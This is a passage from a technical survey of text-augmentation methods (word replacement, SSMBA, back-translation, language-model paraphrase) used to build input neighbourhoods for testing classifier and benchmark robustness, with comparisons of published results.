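Random token replacement overwrites some tokens with others drawn from the vocabulary, without regard to meaning. The result might be "The battery lasts all treaty and the screen is sharp". In the 2023 study, Ng and colleagues replaced up to 15% of tokens this way, using a vocabulary of 50,263 entries. If the draws are uniform and 20 of those entries would fit a given gap, the chance of drawing one of them is 0.04%.

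The copies remain usable because at least 85% of the tokens are unchanged. A reader can still tell that the damaged review is favourable, and so can a good classifier. If the draw replaces "sharp", the review loses its opinion of the screen, but the new word will rarely reverse that opinion. Random replacement mostly removes information, whereas replacing words with similar ones can add false information to a sentence that still looks sound.

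Random word replacement is a useful baseline. If a more carefully constructed neighbourhood ranks models no better, the extra care had no benefit on that task.

### Words predicted from context

A masked language model learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. To make a copy, a program hides a word and draws a replacement according to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible fillers. Hiding "sharp" leaves "The battery lasts all day and the screen is (gap)", which the model might fill with "bright", "clear" or "large".

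Kobayashi did this with an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. Later work mostly uses BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018. *Overlapping Word Removal is All You Need* (2022), a study of classifiers that detect hopeful messages online, uses BERT to replace three to ten words in each text. Even the minimum of three would change 30% of the words in the ten-word review.

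The replacement words needn't be synonyms, which greatly enlarges the neighbourhood. In Kobayashi's example, "the actors are fantastic", "actors" can become "characters", "movies", "stories" or "songs" and the review stays positive. Whether such replacements are acceptable depends on the task. "The camera lasts all day and the screen is sharp" is as favourable as the original, but it discusses a different part, so it would be a bad copy for testing a classifier that sorts reviews by part.

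Kobayashi controls how random the draws are with a temperature, τ, which replaces each of the model's probabilities p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). A low temperature favours the most likely fillers, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose the model allows only four words for the last gap in the review.

| Filler | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 53% | 40% | 33% |
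| clear | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| large | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| dim | 3% | 10% | 16% |

The last row shows the method's typical fault. "The screen is dim" is fluent, but it turns praise into criticism. The model predicts which words are plausible in the gap, and people complain about screens as well as praising them. Kobayashi found that a language model often gives high probability to "bad" and "terrible", as well as "good" and "entertaining", as replacements for "fantastic" in his example. Replacing a function word can also change the sentiment. In one of his experiments, "no" was the seventh most likely replacement for "the", which gives "no actors are fantastic".

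Lowering the temperature makes reversals rarer in this example only because "dim" is the least likely filler. If "bad" is the most likely filler, a low temperature will select it almost every time. Low temperatures also produce the same copy repeatedly.

Kobayashi's solution is to give the language model the correct label. Given a positive label, the model replaced "fantastic" with words such as "funny", "honest" and "entertaining", and given a negative one, with "tired", "forgettable" and "dull". *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* describes a later version built on BERT, which puts the label in the part of the input that normally marks which sentence a word belongs to. These methods need a label for every example, so they suit training but not a neighbourhood test on unlabelled data. A tester could supply the classifier's own prediction instead, but then two classifiers that disagree about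 a review would get different copies of it, and their scores would no longer be comparable.

The fault seems to do little harm in training. Across six classification tasks, Kobayashi's convolutional classifiers averaged 77.5% accuracy both without augmentation and with synonym replacement. Context-based replacement raised this to 78.0%, and adding the labels raised it to 78.2%. Kobayashi describes the improvement as sometimes marginal. Reversals could still be common, because the 0.2-point difference shows only that they had little effect on these classifiers' accuracy.

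### SSMBA: corruption and reconstruction

SSMBA (self-supervised manifold-based augmentation) also uses a masked language model, but it makes each copy by corrupting several tokens at once and then having the model reconstruct them all.

**Corruption.** The program selects a share of the tokens at random. It masks 80% of the selected tokens, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. In the 2023 study, Ng and colleagues selected at most 15% of the tokens. The Amazon reviews in the SSMBA paper average 67 tokens, so at that maximum the program would select about ten, masking eight, replacing one and leaving one unchanged.

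To reconstruct the damaged text, the masked language model assigns a probability to each possible token at each selected position. The program then fills each position by sampling a token from these probabilities.

The 80/10/10 split comes from how BERT and related models are trained. They must predict the original token at every selected position, even where a token is still visible, so they can't rely on visible tokens being correct. SSMBA gives them the same kind of corrupted text they were trained to reconstruct.

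With two of the ten words selected, the review might become "The battery lasts all (gap) and the screen is (gap)". One reconstruction is "The battery lasts all week and the screen is bright". If the corruption stage instead replaced "and" with a random word, giving "The battery lasts all day purple the screen is sharp", the model would probably restore "and", or perhaps choose "but".

As a sampling distribution, the procedure combines the two stages. Let c be the corruption rule, r the reconstruction rule and x̃ a damaged text. Then

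q(x'|x) = Σ over all x̃ of c(x̃|x) × r(x'|x̃)

The sum is needed because different kinds of damage can produce the same copy. For example, "The battery lasts all day and the screen is bright" can result from hiding "sharp" alone, or from hiding both "day" and "sharp" and getting "day" back.

Reconstruction often restores the original token, so the corruption rate overstates how much a copy changes. If the program selects ten tokens of a 67-token review and the model restores half of them, only five change. Random token replacement at the same nominal strength changes nearly all ten, and this difference can affect comparisons of scores from the two methods.

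### Off the surface and back

In the SSMBA paper, Ng and colleagues explain the two stages using the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie on a surface. Corruption moves a sentence off the surface, because people don't write sentences with gaps and random words in them. Reconstruction turns it back into ordinary language, which returns it to the surface, usually at a slightly different point. This approach is attractive for text because nobody has to know the shape of the surface, which the language model has learnt from large amounts of real writing.

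The mathematical support for SSMBA comes from earlier work on denoising autoencoders, networks trained to recover a clean input from a damaged one. If a program repeatedly damages and repairs an example, the long-run distribution of its results approaches that of real data as the network's training set grows. But after many rounds the text could have drifted anywhere on the surface, for example from a phone review to a recipe. SSMBA stops after one round to keep its copies near the original, so the long-run result doesn't establish how good those copies are.

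This method has two weaknesses. The first is that neighbouring fillers may not match, because a masked language model normally fills all its gaps in one pass, with a separate set of probabilities for each. If both "all" and "day" are missing from the review, "lasts all day" and "lasts for hours" might be equally likely under the model. Drawing each word independently then gives "lasts all hours" or "lasts for day" half the time.

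The other weakness, which Kobayashi found, is that replacing words can change a text's label. Positive and negative reviews both lie on the surface of real language, so a positive review returned to that surface can come back negative. Replacing "good" with "bad", for example, leaves the sentence grammatical. Long texts are somewhat safer, because the surrounding sentences usually show whether the writer is pleased, and one reversed word matters less among 200 others.

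When Ng and colleagues used SSMBA for training, they noted that a copy may cross a decision boundary. They therefore tried relabelling the copies with a classifier trained on the original data, a correction that a neighbourhood test does not make.

### What the SSMBA paper found

In their 2020 paper, Ng and colleagues tested SSMBA as a training method on nine datasets, with five copies of each training example. Four datasets concern sentiment and three concern translation. The other two, MNLI and ANLI, concern natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote ANLI's examples to defeat existing models. Ng and colleagues trained models on one domain at a time, such as one category of products, and tested them on others. The table gives average accuracy on the unfamiliar domains, in per cent.

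| Copies used in training | Sentiment, recurrent network | Sentiment, convolutional network | MNLI, RoBERTa | ANLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 67.6 | 80.6 | 43.8 |
| EDA | 63.6 | 65.7 | 80.3 | 42.8 |
| BERT given the label | 66.6 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 43.5 |
| Back-translation | 66.5 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| SSMBA | 67.3 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 43.8 |

SSMBA comes first or ties for first in every column, though its largest gain is 1.8 points. EDA made the sentiment models worse on average, by 2.6 points for the recurrent network and about 2 for the convolutional one. But it raised the convolutional network's accuracy on unfamiliar film reviews from 72.1% to 74.2%, close to SSMBA's 74.7%.

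Ng and colleagues also tested SSMBA on translation, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. SSMBA raised BLEU from 34.7 to 36.1 on a standard German–English benchmark. For a system trained on medical texts, it raised BLEU by 0.4 points on other kinds of text but lowered it by 2.1 points on medical texts. Ng and colleagues suggest that the specialised language differed too much from what the masked language model had learnt. A tester who uses SSMBA on clinical notes or legal contracts will probably have the same problem, because the language model may replace technical terms with everyday ones.

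The paper also varied the method's settings on reviews of baby clothing:

- Accuracy on unfamiliar domains was highest with 45% of tokens corrupted, and differed little below 50%. Even with 95% corrupted, the models did better than those trained without copies.
- Drawing from the full range of tokens worked better than drawing only from the 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 most likely.
- A small reconstruction model with 82 million parameters gave a gain of 0.73 points, and models with 125 million and 355 million both gave 0.78.

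The result at 95% shows why these numbers shouldn't be read as advice for tests. A review with 95% of its tokens corrupted keeps little of its meaning. It could still help in training because, in this experiment, a classifier gave the corrupted copies new labels.

The paper is inconsistent about which task tolerates more change. One sentence says that sentiment analysis is more sensitive to noise than inference, and a later one says the opposite. The settings that worked best support the later sentence. They corrupted 40% of tokens or more in seven of the ten sentiment set-ups, but only 5% to 10% in inference. This is plausible because changing one word can turn an entailment into a contradiction. The 15% limit of the 2023 study is therefore lower than the best rates in most of the sentiment experiments and higher than those in the inference experiments.

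All these results measure the accuracy of the trained models, not how often the copies kept their meaning, which human readers would have to judge. The sentiment models also started from random word vectors, without pretraining. Bayer and colleagues cite a finding that many augmentations don't improve large pretrained models, which are already invariant to them. Such models may all score close to 1 in a neighbourhood test, which would make them hard to rank.

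### How the methods compare

The judgements in the table follow from how each method works and from the errors described above.

| Method | Fluency | Faithfulness to meaning | Variety | Computation per copy | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus synonyms | Good if word forms are right | Good if the sense is right | Low | A lookup | Those with a suitable thesaurus |
| Word-vector neighbours | Fair | Antonyms get through | Moderate | A lookup | Those with enough text to train vectors |
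| EDA | Often ungrammatical | Can lose or move a "not" | Moderate | A lookup or less | Two operations need a thesaurus |
| Random tokens | Poor | Loses whatever it overwrites | Very high | Almost none | Any |
| Masked-word prediction | High | Can reverse the meaning | High | A model run per word, if done one at a time | Those with a masked language model |
| SSMBA | High, with some mismatched fillers | Can reverse the meaning | High | One model run | Those with a masked language model |

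In the lower rows, a fluent copy is not necessarily faithful to its original. A tester who skims fifty copies will notice the damage from EDA, but can easily overlook a fluent copy that reverses the meaning unless they read each copy next to its original.

The compute needed to make the copies matters less than it appears from the table, because the same copies can be used to test every model. With 2,000 reviews in each of ten product categories, ten copies per review come to 200,000 texts, a modest amount of work for a network of RoBERTa's size. The 2023 study evaluated 2,750 sentiment models, so running them on the copies took far more compute than making the copies.

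Language coverage can rule out a method. WordNet is English, and although similar databases exist for many languages, some are much smaller. Wei and Zou link to a Chinese version of EDA by another developer. Replacing a word can also break grammatical agreement in some languages. In German, "Akku" and "Batterie" can both mean battery, but the first takes "der" and the second "die", so swapping only the nouns leaves the wrong article. A masked language model uses the article as context and will tend to predict a noun that fits it.

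For their translation experiments, Ng and colleagues replaced the English RoBERTa with a German BERT. One experiment translated from German into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers, and altered only the German text. Testing a classifier on Romansh text would require a masked language model trained on Romansh. Without one, or a good thesaurus, the remaining options are swapping, deletion, stray punctuation and random tokens.

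## Text neighbourhoods from back-translation and paraphrase

Word replacement keeps a sentence's structure. It cannot turn "The battery lasts all day and the screen is sharp" into "Sharp screen, and I only charge it at night", which another customer with the same opinion might have written. Back-translation and paraphrase by a large language model (a network that writes text in response to instructions) rewrite the whole sentence, so they can change its grammar and word order as well as its vocabulary.

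### Back-translation step by step

Back-translation translates a text into another language, called the pivot, and then back, using one translation model for each direction. The neighbourhood invariance study used German as its pivot. For the review, the two steps might go like this.

1. The English–German model produces "Der Akku hält den ganzen Tag und der Bildschirm ist scharf".
2. The German–English model translates that sentence without seeing the original, and produces "The battery lasts the whole day and the display is crisp".

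Each model writes one token at a time. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and what it has written so far, and a decoding rule picks one. If z stands for the German sentence, the sampling distribution is

q(x'|x) = Σ over all z of p(z|x) × p(x'|z)

In back-translation through German, two English sentences are close neighbours if they share a likely German translation. This is a reasonable definition of nearness because a good translation keeps the meaning, but distinctions that German doesn't make can be lost. For example, "scharf" can mean both "sharp" and "spicy", so a poor model might change "a sharp screen" in a review to "a spicy screen".

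Translation researchers use "back-translation" to mean translating text in one direction only, to make extra training pairs for a translation system. Their experiments are still useful here because they compare decoding rules, and a tester has to choose a rule for each direction of the round trip.

### Beam search, sampling and duplicate copies

The simplest rule, greedy search, always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial translations, often five. At each step, it extends each one with every possible next token and keeps the five most probable results. At the end, it returns the most probable complete sentence it has found. Both rules are deterministic, so ten runs on the same review all give the same sentence.

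This makes the test almost useless. When a neighbourhood consists of the original and ten identical rewrites, its invariance can only be 11/11 or 10/11, so a classifier that changed its answer between the original and the rewrite for every test input would still average 0.91.

Including the lower-ranked candidates from beam search adds less variety than their number suggests. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that beam search candidates often differ by only one or two words. A classifier will probably treat most of them alike.

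Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, which gives more variety and more mistakes. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) measured the variety with perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. Human sentences scored 75, beam search 72, and unrestricted sampling 500. In one example, sampling began a translation with "Mr President", although the German sentence addressed nobody. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives a worse case, in which unrestricted sampling added a second sentence unrelated to the source.

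Sampling only from the more probable tokens avoids most of this. One method samples from the ten most probable tokens at each step, which lowered the perplexity to 87. Nucleus sampling instead uses the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) included it as a possible middle ground between the repetitive output of beam search and the inaccurate output of unrestricted sampling.

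Ng and colleagues sampled at a maximum temperature of 0.7. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that sampling turns into greedy search as the temperature approaches zero. As that happens, the duplicates return. For a simplified example of how quickly they return, suppose the model generates ten words when translating back into the original language, choosing each independently from two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%.

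| Temperature | Chance that a draw is the most probable sentence | Expected number of distinct sentences in ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 35% | 6.9 |

Duplicates are expected when sampling from a q that gives some rewordings a high probability, and removing them would shift the weight towards unlikely rewordings. But ten draws that contain only four distinct sentences provide much less information than ten different sentences, so a tester should report the number of distinct sentences along with the number of draws.

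### Temperature and pivot as strength

Temperature measures the strength of an augmentation less uniformly than degrees of rotation do. At a temperature of 0.7, back-translation may leave a short sentence with one obvious translation unchanged but replace half the words in a long or idiomatic one. The same temperature can therefore test one dataset considerably more severely than another.

The choice of pivot language also affects how much the text changes. German is closely related to English, and many sentences come back nearly word for word. A more distant language usually causes more rewording, and a second pivot adds further changes. The pivot also affects what information is lost. Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so the model translating back into English must guess. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* found that beam search favours the more frequent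 gendered pronouns, which suggests that the model would choose the same pronoun nearly every time. This hardly matters for a sentiment classifier, but it may change the correct answer for a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to.

Raising the temperature makes each model more likely to produce low-probability text, including plain errors, whereas a distant pivot language can cause large changes even when both models output their highest-scoring translations. A tester who wants more varied copies might try a second pivot language before raising the temperature very far, if good translation models exist for that language.

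### What the round trip can lose

**Names and technical terms** are at risk because they are rare. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* compared beam search with sampling at the same overall translation quality and found that beam search was consistently worse on rare words. Suppose a review of Microsoft's Surface tablet says "The Surface still looks new". If the model translates the name as an ordinary noun, it will write "Oberfläche", the German word for a surface, and the sentence may come back as "The finish still looks new". This is still positive, but it no longer contains the name a classifier would need to identify the product.

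Back-translation tends to flatten tone, because slang and exaggeration often have no close equivalent in the other language and the safest translation is a neutral one. "This battery is an absolute beast" could return as "This battery is very good". Both are positive, but the sentiment models in the central study predict a rating from one to five stars, and the second may deserve one star fewer.

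Qualifiers are short and easy to drop. If "The battery usually lasts all day" loses its "usually", the review's star rating probably stays the same. In natural language inference, however, the loss can change the correct label, because "the battery always lasts all day" contradicts the original sentence but not obviously the shortened one.

Back-translation tests depend on the quality of the translation models. English-German models have millions of sentence pairs to learn from, so most copies will be sound. In a language with little translated text, a classifier may appear unstable only because the copies are poor, so scores from different languages aren't comparable. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* found that sampling gave better training data than plain beam search except where translated text was scarce. The likely reason for the exception is that a weak model gives too much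 probability to wrong words. A tester with such a model should therefore keep the temperature low and accept more duplicates.

In the central study, back-translation ranked models reasonably well, though usually not as well as the best word-level method. The models in that study were classifiers with a fixed list of labels. To test large language models, testers now mostly use another language model to paraphrase the text instead.

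### Paraphrase by a large language model

Here the sampling distribution depends on the generator, the instruction, the temperature and any later filters. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each exam question five times. They instructed it to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and make every version unique.

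Each of those requests affects which texts the neighbourhood contains. Avoiding negations reduces the risk of reversing a question, but also removes wordings that real people use. Asking for five unique versions in one reply prevents duplicates, but the model conditions each version on the earlier ones, so the five are not independent draws. Five separate requests would give a different set.

Filters change the distribution again. Let g be the generator's own distribution under a given instruction and temperature, let a(x, x') be 1 if a copy passes the filters and 0 if it fails, and let Z(x) be the share of copies that pass. Then

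q(x'|x) = g(x'|x) × a(x, x') / Z(x)

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used three filters on rewordings by GPT-4.1 mini.

1. The rewording must share less than 80% of its words with the original, counted against the shorter of the two.
2. GPT-4.1 mini, now acting as judge, must agree that both ask for the same information.
3. A separate inference model must find that each version follows from the other.

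The overlap filter alone would reject most of the copies in the last section. "The battery lasts all day and the display is sharp" shares nine of its ten words with the original review, and a ten-word copy would need at least three changed words to pass. Questions whose rewordings mostly fail one filter or another end up with few copies, so the test is less thorough for them.

Nobody outside the company can write down g for a commercial model, because its weights are private. The company may also update or withdraw the model, after which the same prompt may give different copies or none. Publishing the prompt is therefore not enough to let others repeat a test. Lunardi and colleagues also published all their rewordings, so others can repeat their test on the same questions but can't extend it to new ones under the same q.

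A paraphraser can also be trained to find equivalent wordings that cause wrong answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes one trained against a single small question-answering model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its rewordings also caused errors in larger models and on other datasets. Because these paraphrases test something close to the worst case, their failure rate can't be compared with one from ordinary paraphrases, even if a reader would find both sets equally faithful.

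### When the generator is also a contestant

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on rewordings written by GPT-4o mini, which was one of the 34. Faghih and colleagues likewise tested GPT-4.1 mini on its own rewordings. A model may handle its own phrasing better than another model's. GPT-4.1 mini also has an advantage because it judges which rewordings to keep. If it misreads one, it is likely to reject the rewording as a different question and so never be tested on it, while other models are still tested on rewordings that only they misread.

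The results of Faghih and colleagues don't show a large advantage for GPT-4.1 mini. Averaged over all wordings, it lost 0.5, 2.4, 5.3 and 4.4 percentage points of accuracy on the four benchmarks, while the larger GPT-4.1 lost 0.9, 2.6, 4.3 and 3.9. But the two models are closely related, so any advantage may also have extended to GPT-4.1.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports an experiment with two models of about 7 billion parameters, from Mistral and Qwen, in which one model paraphrased questions and the other answered them. On two sets of school science questions, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points whichever model was answering, so the drop is unlikely to be peculiar to one model's style. To measure directly whether models do better on their own rewordings, a tester would need to have every model answer rewordings from every generator, including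 itself, and compare the drops.

### What happens to benchmark results

Lunardi et al. and Faghih et al. reworded the questions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang et al. (2025) kept the questions and reworded the instructions around them to find out how much of the reported sensitivity the scoring method causes.

| | Lunardi and colleagues | Faghih and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
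| Models | 33 open models and GPT-4o mini | Nine open models, and four from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 | Four open models, two small GPT models and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Benchmarks | Six, all multiple-choice | Two of factual questions, two of mathematics | Three multiple-choice, three open-ended |
| Wordings | The original and five rewordings | The original and the rewordings that passed the filters | 12 templates, reworded by GPT-4o |
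| Check of meaning | Indirect, from the pattern of answers | The filters, and people's judgements of about 1,250 pairs | Task content kept the same |
| Scoring | The model's most probable answer token | Graded answers for facts, matched numbers for mathematics | Conventional scoring compared with a language model as judge |

Lunardi and colleagues used about 53,000 questions. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings of 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth rewording, compared with about 0.59 on the original questions, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with Kendall's tau between the original and reworded rankings above 0.9 on every benchmark.

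Lunardi and colleagues have only weak evidence that their rewordings preserve the meaning of the questions. They argue that the rewordings are sound partly because the number of distinct answers rose steadily as they added wordings, but that number can never fall when a wording is added, and rewordings that changed the question would raise it too. They plan to check the rewordings by hand. Some models may also have seen the original questions in training, in which case the drop in accuracy measures lost memorisation as well as sensitivity to wording. Lunardi and colleagues raise this possibility because more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

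Larger models were generally more consistent. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated among models with more than 15 billion parameters (0.79) but negatively correlated among smaller ones (−0.51), because some smaller models gave the same wrong answer regardless of wording. *RoParQ* (2025), which reworded questions from four benchmarks, also found that consistency usually rises with size. Fine-tuning small models on paraphrases made them as consistent as much larger ones, so a high consistency score may partly reflect training on paraphrases.

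Faghih and colleagues also found that average accuracy was steadier than the results on individual questions. They used deterministic decoding, so none of the variation came from random sampling in the tested models. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but for the worst combinations of model and benchmark, 23% of questions had a majority result across their wordings that differed from the result for the original wording. Up to 47% of questions had at least two different results among their wordings.

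Those results include declining to answer as well as right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, but the two results differed on 21.8% of questions. At most 15.9% of questions (9.1% + 6.8%) could have had a right answer in either result, so on at least 5.9% of questions, GPT-3.5 must have moved between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

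The people who checked the question pairs judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset. That is good for a single rewording, but if 5% of rewordings changed the question, nearly a quarter of sets of five would contain at least one that did. This would inflate the 47% figure more than the 23% one, because a single bad rewording rarely changes the majority.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, look a little suspicious for this reason. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points when averaged over wordings. They ranged from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which solved 63% of the original problems, to GPT-4.1, which solved 94%. If sensitivity to wording were the only cause, the stronger models should lose less. If a small share of the rewordings dropped a needed number or condition, every capable model would lose about the same amount. Memorisation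 of the original problems could have a similar effect, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### How much comes from the scoring method

A conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. If the model would have written "The answer is B", the probability it assigns to "B" as the first token may be tiny. A small change to the instructions can then change which option scores highest, even though the model's written answer would have stayed the same.

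Hua and colleagues found that the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the model wrote its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, though with only four models a single swap changes the correlation a lot. On MATH, where the conventional method already recognised equivalent expressions, using the judge made almost no difference.

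This explains much of the sensitivity to instructions, but not everything that happens when the questions change. Faghih and colleagues graded written answers and, on mathematics, treated forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal, yet answers still changed. Lunardi and colleagues' figures are harder to interpret because they took the most probable token as the model's answer. Keeping the instructions fixed should limit the problem, but their six weakest models had almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That pattern would arise if those models nearly always chose the same option number.

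The human check by Hua and colleagues also qualifies their own conclusion. People graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27% they were mixed, with no automatic scoring to blame. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, and it is consistent with stable averages, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. A neighbourhood test looks at single inputs, and there the 27% matters more. (Twelve templates also give a model more chances to slip than six wordings do.)

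The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking, and grading generated answers isn't automatically fairer than comparing probabilities. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge and found that Gemma 4 scored 86.6% when the evaluator compared probabilities but 45.7% when it graded generated answers, while Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9%. The questions and models were the same under both methods. Before attributing a change in score to wording, a tester should check whether the change also appears under a second scoring method.

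### Failures that aren't the model's fault

Software engineers call this kind of test metamorphic testing. It checks a relation between two outputs when nobody knows the correct output for either. For example, a sorting program should give the same result for a list and a shuffled copy of it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a collection of 191 such relations for language tasks, drawn from a review of 1,024 papers. One of the simplest is that a paraphrased input should produce the same output as the original.

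*LLMORPH* (2026) reports on a program that applied 36 of these relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 561,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers read 937 of the failures and found that 0% to 70% were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. If 70% of a relation's failures were false alarms, a measured failure rate of 18% would mean a real rate of about 5%.

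A test can raise a false alarm because the altered copy no longer means the same as the original, or because the program scores two answers as different when they agree in meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) attributes 31% of the false alarms in question answering to shortcomings of the similarity score used to compare answers. Its false-alarm rates were similar to those from earlier work on older language systems, which suggests that language and the tests cause most of the false alarms.

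Repeating the tests doesn't separate false alarms from real failures. The same paper reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, so random output isn't the main cause. But in the hand-checked cases, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. Because a badly worded copy can fail every time, someone has to read a sample of the failures next to their originals before treating the failure rate as a property of the model.

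## Which neighbourhood suits which modality and task

Ng and colleagues (2023) ran the largest direct comparison of neighbourhoods. They scored the same models with several neighbourhoods and checked which scores best tracked accuracy on unfamiliar data. A mixture of image operations did best on most sets of photographs. The choice of method mattered little for product reviews when the models were pretrained, but it mattered more for sentence pairs. One text method failed completely on clinical notes.

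### How the study compared neighbourhoods

Ng and colleagues count 4,644 models, about four fifths of them text classifiers.

| Task | Models | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Large photographs | 401 | Trained on ImageNet, tested on seven sets that differ from it |
| Small photographs | 430 | Trained on CIFAR-10 or the similar CINIC-10, tested on related sets |
| Digits | 54 | Trained on photographed house numbers, tested on handwritten digits, plain and coloured |
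| Reviews | 2,418 convolutional networks (CNNs) and 332 RoBERTa models | Ten Amazon product categories, rated from one to five stars |
| Sentence pairs | 796 CNNs and 213 RoBERTa models | MNLI, with five genres for training and ten for testing |

Some of these counts are doubtful. The study's appendix lists 196 ImageNet models by name, not 401. The total of 112,118 evaluations isn't very informative, because it includes 10 evaluations for each CNN trained on reviews but 50 for each CNN trained on sentence pairs, even though both tasks have ten domains.

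The ImageNet models were public and had many different designs. For the text tasks, Ng and colleagues trained their own models, varying settings such as batch size and dropout. They stopped training each model when its training loss fell to a set level, and discarded models that never reached it. This makes it less likely that a model scored badly only because its training stopped too early.

They then averaged each model's invariance over the original and ten copies of each input, and compared this average with the model's accuracy. Besides Kendall's tau, they used the mean error of the predicted accuracies, in percentage points, and R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores accounts for. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points and the line's errors have a standard deviation of 5, R² is 1 − 25/100, or 0.75.

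### ATC, the cheaper alternative

A neighbourhood test runs the model eleven times per input, so it should outperform methods that run it only once to justify the extra computation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one such single-run method, average thresholded confidence (ATC).

1. Give each prediction a confidence score. ATC-MC uses the highest class probability. ATC-NE uses negative entropy, Σ p log p, which is highest when one class has all the probability.
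2. On labelled data from the training domain, find the threshold at which the share of inputs scoring below it equals the model's error rate.
3. On unlabelled data from the new domain, take the share of inputs below the same threshold as the predicted error rate.

Suppose a classifier gets 80% of its validation reviews right, and 80% of all the validation reviews have a confidence above 0.7. ATC then sets its threshold at 0.7. If 65% of the reviews in a new category have a confidence above 0.7, ATC predicts 65% accuracy there.

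ATC needs the model's probabilities and some labelled data from the training domain, while neighbourhood invariance needs only the model's predicted classes. However, ATC predicts accuracy directly, and converting invariance into accuracy requires labels from the new domain. Ng and colleagues treated ATC's predictions as a score like any other, so their comparison doesn't reflect this advantage.

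Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that no method can work for every kind of domain shift without further assumptions. Suppose, for example, that half the reviews in the training domain are positive, and the word "great" appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative ones. A classifier that calls a review positive whenever it contains "great" is right 80% of the time. In a new domain, 80% of reviews contain the word.

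- If positive reviews have simply become more common, and each kind uses "great" as often as before, the classifier's accuracy rises to 87%.
- If a review with "great" is still positive 75% of the time, and one without it still negative 87.5% of the time, accuracy falls to 77.5%.

The unlabelled reviews could be identical in both cases. ATC would then give the same estimate for both, and so would any neighbourhood test.

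### Photographs and digits

The table gives R² for each method, with tau in brackets. The ImageNet shifts are six of the seven ImageNet test sets, excluding ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

| Method | ImageNet shifts | ImageNet-A | Small photographs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 0.709 (0.724) | 0.577 (0.586) | 0.899 (0.768) | 0.764 (0.642) |
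| Translation | 0.587 (0.604) | 0.468 (0.439) | 0.732 (0.607) | 0.685 (0.667) |
| Random erasing | 0.492 (0.555) | 0.446 (0.517) | 0.518 (0.411) | 0.153 (−0.135) |
| Flip and crop | 0.603 (0.691) | 0.679 (0.589) | 0.417 (0.371) | 0.208 (−0.316) |
| ATC-NE | 0.607 (0.703) | 0.209 (0.248) | 0.655 (0.548) | 0.616 (0.637) |
| ATC-MC | 0.622 (0.691) | 0.159 (0.190) | 0.640 (0.544) | 0.692 (0.682) |

RandAugment has the highest R² in every column except ImageNet-A. Its lead is clearest on small photographs, where its mean error was 3.1 points. Translation and ATC-MC ranked the models slightly better than RandAugment on digits.

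On digits, flip and crop did much worse than the weak but usable relation suggested by their R² of 0.208. Their tau was −0.316, which means that the more invariant of two models was the less accurate one in about two pairs out of three. Picking the digit classifier most invariant to flips and crops would therefore have been worse than picking one at random.

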